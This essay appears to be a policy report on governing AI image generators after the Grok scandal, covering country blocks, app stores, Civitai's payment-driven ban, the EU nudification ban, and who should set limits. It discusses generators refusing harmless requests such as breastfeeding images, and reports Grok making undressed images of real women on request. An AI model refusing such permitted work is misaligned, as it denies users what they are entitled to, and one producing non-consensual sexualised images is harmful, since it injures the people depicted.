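Such a block affects everyone in the country who uses Grok, including people who only want help with their homework. Users can easily evade it with a VPN, which makes them seem to be somewhere else. Like X's geoblocking, it also doesn't stop a user abroad from making a picture of a woman in Jakarta. Its main effect is on the company, which loses a market and receives bad publicity until it offers concessions.

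All three governments had restored access by early February, after promises of better safeguards. X announced its stricter limits on January 14, while the blocks were in place, and they may well have contributed to that decision. But investigations, press coverage and threats of action in larger markets came in the same two weeks, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects. Reuters published its unflattering test of Grok's new limits on February 3, after all three governments had lifted their blocks. They might have obtained more in return for restoring access if they had run a similar test first.

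### App stores that left Grok in place

On January 9, US senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until the companies behind the apps dealt with the pictures. The senators were asking the stores to apply their existing rules against apps that produce this kind of material. Neither store removed either app, and downloads of the Grok app rose that month.

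Removal would not have been technically difficult. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, on the same day the US Justice Department demanded it. The senators cited this in their letter. But X is a much bigger app with many harmless uses, and its owner is rich, litigious and politically powerful. App stores may be unwilling to remove a large app even when it does more damage than a small one they would remove within hours.

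Removing the apps would also have left the Grok website running, but it would have cut off new users and updates on most phones. That makes the stores an attractive target for anyone who wants a fast result. In Europe, the decision is no longer entirely up to Apple and Google. On December 2, the Commission asked them whether they had properly assessed the risk that their stores fuel gender-based violence, and an inadequate answer could lead to a case like Temu's.

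### How card payments changed Civitai

Payment companies can force a change within days. Civitai is a website where people share image models and small add-ons for them. Users had trained many of these to reproduce a particular real person's face. In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content in the hope of keeping its card processor, but the processor dropped it anyway. 404 Media reported on May 20 that Civitai was about to lose card payments, and on May 23 Civitai banned all models and pictures depicting real people. It told users it needed the ban to continue talks with other payment partners.

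Years of criticism over fake pornography had not led to that rule. Most of a site's customers pay by card, so losing its payment processor threatens almost all of its income at once. A regulator can impose a fine only after a long procedure, and the site can keep operating in the meantime.

The change was also indiscriminate. Civitai removed models that drew politicians for satire along with models made for pornography, because it had to satisfy a payment company and was in no position to argue about individual cases. Nobody had voted for the rule, and users who lost harmless models could not appeal to a regulator or court. Card companies mainly want to avoid legal trouble and scandal, so their pressure is useful against nudification sites but can also harm artists who make lawful adult work.

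Two months later, 404 Media found that more than 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. People who had already downloaded a model could also keep using it. Payment companies can pressure a business by threatening its income, but this doesn't work on volunteers who share copies for free.

Pressure from payment companies could in principle have worked on Grok. After January 9, everyone who used @Grok to edit a picture was a paying subscriber, so a card company was indirectly involved in each of those edits. Ofcom can seek a court order against payment providers, which would let Britain use the same pressure, with a judge deciding whether it was proportionate.

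### How long each measure took

The measures against Grok can share one clock, starting on December 25, 2025, when X's users got the edit button.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Days after the edit button | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's block | January 10 | 16 | Lifted by early February |
| Ofcom's investigation of X | Opened January 12 | 18 | Narrowed in October; no provisional finding |
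| The Commission's DSA case | Opened January 26 | 32 | Still open in December |
| The EU ban on nudification systems | Applied from December 2 | 342 | In force; nine of ten leading sites online that day |

Opening an investigation does little to a company by itself, so the regulators were slower than the second and third rows suggest. Only the block affected users immediately, and it was the first measure to end. Civitai banned depictions of real people three days after the report that it was losing card payments, although the processor had been pressing it for longer than that.

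The ban passed quickly for European legislation, partly because legislators added it to a bill already under way, whose main purpose was to simplify the AI Act. The EU adopted the law on July 8, and it entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was almost a year after the pictures that had made the ban urgent, so it is more useful against future products than against the one that caused the outcry.

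### New rules or better enforcement

Vergnolle doubts that new legal provisions are the best response when regulators have not vigorously enforced existing ones. The case of X supports this. Long before the scandal, X had a duty to assess its risks, and its reports were public. A regulator who read them could have noticed that they left out the chatbot built into the site and demanded an explanation. If X had then been required to test Grok's image editing before releasing it, some of the January pictures might never have been made. The new ban adds little to the existing rules, because its maximum fine is only one percentage point higher and it does not cover most of X's bikini pictures.

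The new ban can also fail as the old rules did, because a regulator that takes years to judge a missing risk report may be no faster at judging whether a safeguard was "reasonable and adequate", which is a more technical question.

Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, counters that victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering a picture, but "now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The DSA, the older set of platform rules, mostly concerns how material spreads. It applies in full only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The ten nudification sites together had 6.3 million visits, so even the strictest enforcement would not have forced any of them to write a risk report. Similarly, stricter enforcement by Ofcom could not have closed Britain's gap on private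 chatbot pictures.

Europe already had a suitable law for dealing with X, and using it earlier would probably have achieved more than the ban will. But the EU did need a new rule for websites whose whole business is undressing people in images. National authorities now have to find out who runs nine such sites, some perhaps far outside Europe, while also enforcing the rest of the AI Act.

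## Who ought to decide

The company behind an image generator still decides most of what it will draw, because laws such as the EU's new ban cover only a small share of pictures. Five others have a claim to make or share that decision: the user, the person depicted, the public, the state and an independent board.

### The company and the user

A company can argue that it should set the limits because it built the software, knows how it fails and can change it within days. It can also argue that it shouldn't have to make pictures it finds repugnant, any more than a print shop should have to print them, and that customers who dislike its rules can go to a competitor. Midjourney takes roughly this view when it tells users that its decision making is not a democracy.

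Jang, explaining OpenAI's looser rules of March 2025, took the opposite view, arguing that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. But a permissive default is also a company's decision. OpenAI's staff chose the opt-out list and the looser rule on swastikas, and people whose faces end up in strangers' pictures had no part in either choice.

Jang could reply that the two defaults aren't equivalent, because a refusal binds everyone while a permission lets each user choose whether to make the picture. That is a good answer when the picture affects only the user, but when it affects somebody else, the company has let a stranger decide for that person.

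Elon Musk has placed responsibility for AI-generated images on the user. In a January 2026 post quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), he wrote that Grok makes images "only according to user requests" and refuses anything illegal. On this view, the company is no more to blame for a picture than a pencil maker is for a drawing. But an image company, unlike a pencil maker, can see what a customer wants before it makes the picture. Taylor Wessing observed that nobody seemed to regularly enforce Grok's own terms against pornographic likenesses, so users had little reason to fear punishment.

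The user's claim to decide is much stronger when the image shows no real person. Riccio and colleagues point out that every prompt in their audit returned thousands of results on Google's image search, where users can turn off the SafeSearch filter, while the image generators offered no comparable choice. The researchers accept that a search engine finds pictures other people made, whereas a generator makes new ones. For a nude of an invented adult, that difference seems too small to justify taking the choice away from every adult user.

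### The person in the picture

The person depicted has the best claim to decide when a picture is intimate, but even a victim who knows about the picture may have trouble reporting it. In the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, an Instagram user reported a video that impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. Meta told the Board that it doesn't generally rely on reports from third parties, because it can't verify that they speak for the person depicted, and false claims could lead it to remove pictures that consenting adults had shared. The Board proposed letting users name trusted friends or relatives in advance who can report for them. It also considered matching users' faces against new posts, as YouTube does, but rejected this because of privacy risks and bias in face recognition.

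Consent can matter even when an image isn't sexual. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a fake video made from a news interview with a young volunteer who worked on women's health. It showed her announcing an official health job and giving dietary advice while eating junk food. Meta left it up because its rule on "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not cover invented conduct. The Board overturned that decision on September 17, 2026.

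Like OpenAI's opt-out list, a general right to refuse would let powerful people veto satire. Private people should arguably have more control than politicians, but somebody then has to decide who counts as private. The volunteer, for example, had appeared on the news, but that hardly makes her a public figure.

### Where consent answers the charge of censorship

When governments condemned Grok's images of undressed women, Musk called the effort to stop the pictures an "excuse for censorship", NYU Stern reported. 3PB's *Grok around and find out. Or not*, an article from a barristers' chambers, replied that freedom of expression "has never been an unconditional licence". That is true, but it does not establish where the limit should be.

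Consent is a good place to set the limit for AI-generated nude images of real people. A rule that stops a man from using AI to undress a colleague in a photo still lets him express any opinion he wants. He can write whatever he likes about her, draw an imaginary woman, or ask her permission to use her likeness.

Consent is a bad test for political satire, and it doesn't work for invented people or symbols either, because nobody can give permission for a Nazi flag in a history lesson or an invented nude figure in a drawing class. A ban on either needs some other justification. The free-expression objection to limits is strongest in these cases, and it applies to companies as well as governments. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) cites the think tank's earlier finding that AI companies' vague rules often restricted speech unduly, though some models had become more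 open by April 2025.

### One rule for every culture

Riccio and colleagues argue more broadly that a few US companies impose their own norms about bodies on everybody else. They call this "a new form of cultural colonization" and trace it partly to Puritan ideas of modesty. In their view, a generator that refuses to show menstruation or childbirth reinforces the taboo around them.

The explanation that bans on nudity come from America's Puritan history is doubtful. Stability AI, one of the five companies studied, is based in London, and xAI, an American company like OpenAI, offered a "spicy" mode. A company might also ban nudity just to keep its advertisers, its place in an app store or its card processor. But the complaint about power doesn't depend on the motive, because a midwife in Nairobi who can't get a picture of a breastfeeding baby has no say in the rule either way.

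The same rules can be too loose for other people. Experts told the Oversight Board that many platforms use Western definitions of sexual harm, which focus on nudity and sexual acts. In some conservative communities, a fake picture of a fully clothed woman with men can lead to forced marriage or violence. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) mentions an 18-year-old in Pakistan whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photo of her with a man went viral.

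A company could try to satisfy everyone by refusing whatever any culture objects to, but the refusals would add up. If ten communities each objected to 5 percent of requests, and their objections were independent, the company would refuse

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

of all requests. If it refused only what all ten objected to, it would refuse almost nothing. Real objections overlap, so the gap between the two policies would be smaller, but neither would suit most of the ten.

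Separate rules for each country fail for real people, because a user in Texas can make a picture of a woman in Lahore, though they would work better for invented subjects. Asking the woman avoids this problem, since she knows how the picture could harm her where she lives and the company doesn't have to define what is indecent there. For other images, Riccio and colleagues want task forces or open forums that include marginalised communities. These might correct an indefensible refusal, such as the one for breastfeeding, more easily than they could settle a real disagreement about nudity.

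### What the public wants

Fontana and colleagues summarise a 2024 survey by Brigham and colleagues, in which participants strongly opposed both making and sharing fake intimate images without consent, especially when the images showed sexual acts. Opinions varied with gender, the participant's relationship to the creator and views on sexual consent.

More recently, pollsters have asked more directly what the rules should be. During the Grok scandal, YouGov put similar questions to people in Britain and the United States, and published the results in *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images, say Britons* and *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026). The American poll covered 1,133 adults and has a margin of error of 3.9 points.

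| Should AI tools be allowed to make these? | Britain: no | Britain: yes | US: no | US: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Undressed" images of adults | 87% | 5% | 80% | 9% |
| Realistic images of public figures | 72% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

In the American poll, "undressed" meant wearing underwear, lingerie or a bikini, without nudity. Four in five Americans would therefore forbid pictures that the EU's ban does not cover. Views on realistic images of public figures differed much more by sex than by party. Such images would be allowed by 27 percent of men and 10 percent of women, while 65 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans would forbid them.

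Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports that 84 percent of Americans surveyed online in August 2025 wanted protection against unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice and likeness, while 7 percent disagreed. A smaller share, 75 percent, supported a right to license one's likeness for AI training. One of the researchers suggested that people may care more about preventing harm than about owning their image.

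People outside Britain and America share these views. The Future of Free Speech (2025) surveyed people in 33 countries in October 2024 and found widespread scepticism about using AI to make offensive content, especially deepfakes of politicians. Most respondents wanted both governments and companies to restrict generative AI. In the United States, only 21.5 percent tolerated deepfakes of politicians, according to Reason. NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* reports that India and Pakistan were among the most permissive countries on AI-generated speech. A company therefore can't assume that people in socially conservative countries want stricter rules on everything.

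A company that followed these polls would refuse every realistic picture of a president, even a flattering one. The same public dislikes that idea when a question mentions who would impose the ban. In a poll for FIRE (2025), an American free speech group, 81 percent worried that officials would abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism of themselves. Good Authority's *What we learned about free speech in 2025* describes a similar inconsistency in one study, where 74 percent of Americans called free speech a "core value" but many readily supported punishing people after reading about specific cases of threatening speech.

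A citizens' panel could deal with this better than a poll, because its members would hear the objections before they voted. Such panels have rarely been tried for image rules. The closest thing at Meta is the Oversight Board's call for public comments, which is open to anyone but doesn't draw a representative sample. For its decision on the impersonated woman, the Board received 13 comments that met its terms. Only one came from Latin America, although the Board listed Colombia, Mexico and Peru as the countries concerned. The comments still seem to have mattered. Some commenters argued that restricting the video to adults was the wrong remedy and that friends should be able to report on a victim's behalf, and the Board agreed on both points.

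Even a well-run panel could vote to forbid something harmless that a minority values, such as nude art. A company could reduce that risk by letting the panel set general priorities while protecting some kinds of images, including satire, from a majority vote. The company would have to name those kinds in advance.

### The state

Only a state can force every company in its territory to follow the same rule, and voters can remove the politicians who made it. NYU Stern argued after the Grok scandal that voluntary safeguards had failed and that countries needed common minimum standards, because each was fighting the same harm alone.

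Politicians who write laws on AI-generated images have a conflict of interest, because they also appear in those images. Early in 2026, FIRE (2026) was tracking bills in 14 US states that would make some AI depictions of politicians a crime. FIRE has argued that laws against political deepfakes let governments censor satire and dissent. The group campaigns on this issue, and some of the bills may be narrow, but careful wording doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

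A law limited to intimate images mostly avoids this conflict. For other images, even democracies would set different limits. Éléonore Caroit, a French legislator quoted in GZERO Media's *Should AI content be protected as free speech?*, thinks the French have "a higher tolerance to some sort of regulation" than Americans do.

### The Oversight Board's record

An independent board doesn't have to sell a product or win an election. The main working example is Meta's Oversight Board, although it reviews posts on Meta's platforms and does not directly control what an image generator will draw. The Independent reports that Meta funds the board and can choose whether to accept its policy suggestions.

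In July 2024 the Board ruled on explicit AI pictures of two famous women, one Indian and one American. Meta's software had automatically removed the picture of the American because an identical one was already in a bank of forbidden images. The report about the picture of the Indian woman closed automatically after 48 hours without a review. Meta said it had relied on news coverage to add the American picture to the bank, and there had been none of the Indian one. Meta removed the picture of the Indian woman only after the Board took up the case.

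The Board also made four recommendations. Almost two years later, it described what had happened to them:

| What the Board recommended in 2024 | What Meta had done |
|---|---|
| Move the rule on sexualised fakes from the harassment policy to the one on sexual exploitation | Added AI-generated images to the second policy in October 2025 and considered the matter settled; the Board did not |
| Say "non-consensual" in place of "derogatory" | Did not expect to make this change |
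| Replace "photoshop" with a broader term | Was still working on it |
| Treat the use of AI as a sign that consent is missing | Did not adopt it |

The record is poor, especially since two of the four requests concerned only the wording of a rule. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 17, 2026, the Board decided the health campaigner's case and another about a Scottish councillor, and made nine more recommendations. The decision in the councillor's case came ten months after the fake appeared on Facebook.

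A board this slow can't protect an individual victim from a particular picture. It is more useful for testing a company's reasoning, because it publishes its arguments and the views of members who disagreed. Meta carries out its rulings on individual posts. An image company that wanted outsiders to bind it could go further and give a board the final say on some of its generator's rules.

### A prime minister in a deckchair

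Suppose a country has had a winter of floods, and a user wants to attack cuts to flood defences. The user asks for a realistic photo of the serving prime minister in a deckchair on a flooded high street, drinking a cocktail while residents carry out their ruined furniture.

| Who decides | Likely answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Depends on the company | Weighs complaints, cost and its own taste |
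| User | Make it | It is a political opinion |
| Prime minister | Refuse | It is insulting and might fool someone |
| Public, going by the polls | Refuse | Most people oppose realistic images of public figures |
| State | Depends on the country | Free speech law in some, deepfake law in others |
| Independent board | Allow it, probably with a label | Satire is legitimate, but viewers should know it is fake |

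OpenAI would probably make a picture of a prime minister who hadn't opted out, unless its checks flagged the picture as one people might mistake for a real photo. Midjourney banned images of Biden and Trump in 2024, so during an election it might refuse the request to avoid having to judge the picture.

The Oversight Board's answer is a guess based on earlier cases. AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024) reports that the Board let Meta leave up an altered video of President Biden but called its policy "incoherent". Later that year, Meta conceded that it had been wrong to remove a picture of candidates, according to the Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024).

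The Scottish councillor's case is the closest to the deckchair picture in realism. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a fake video showed her excusing rape by refugees. A majority ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech against refugees. Without the hate speech, a majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred a milder label, and another would still have removed the video, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice. The deckchair picture attacks only the prime minister, so the "High Risk AI" label is more likely than removal.

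Meta has argued that comedy may not need a label. It left one off a fake video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar because it thought the video was "intended for comedic effect", according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026). The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* says hundreds of users had reported it. The Board never ruled, because the video disappeared from Facebook first, and Magyar has since become prime minister, WITNESS notes. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, had told the Board that "Labelling AI-generated satire doesn't defuse the joke." That seems right for the deckchair picture, which is just as funny with a label. The label won't help much if somebody copies the picture without it, so the company should also mark the file when it makes the image.

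The prime minister and the government have the weakest claims to decide, because both gain from a refusal. The polls also carry little weight, since YouGov did not ask about satire or labelled pictures. The user should be able to make this image under a published rule that the company applies equally to every party, and an outside board should hear complaints about how the company applies it. If the user asked for a picture of the prime minister taking a bribe in a realistic office, the company would have good reason to refuse, because voters could easily mistake it for evidence. If the user wanted a picture of the prime minister in underwear, the decision should depend on the prime minister's consent, as it would for anyone else.
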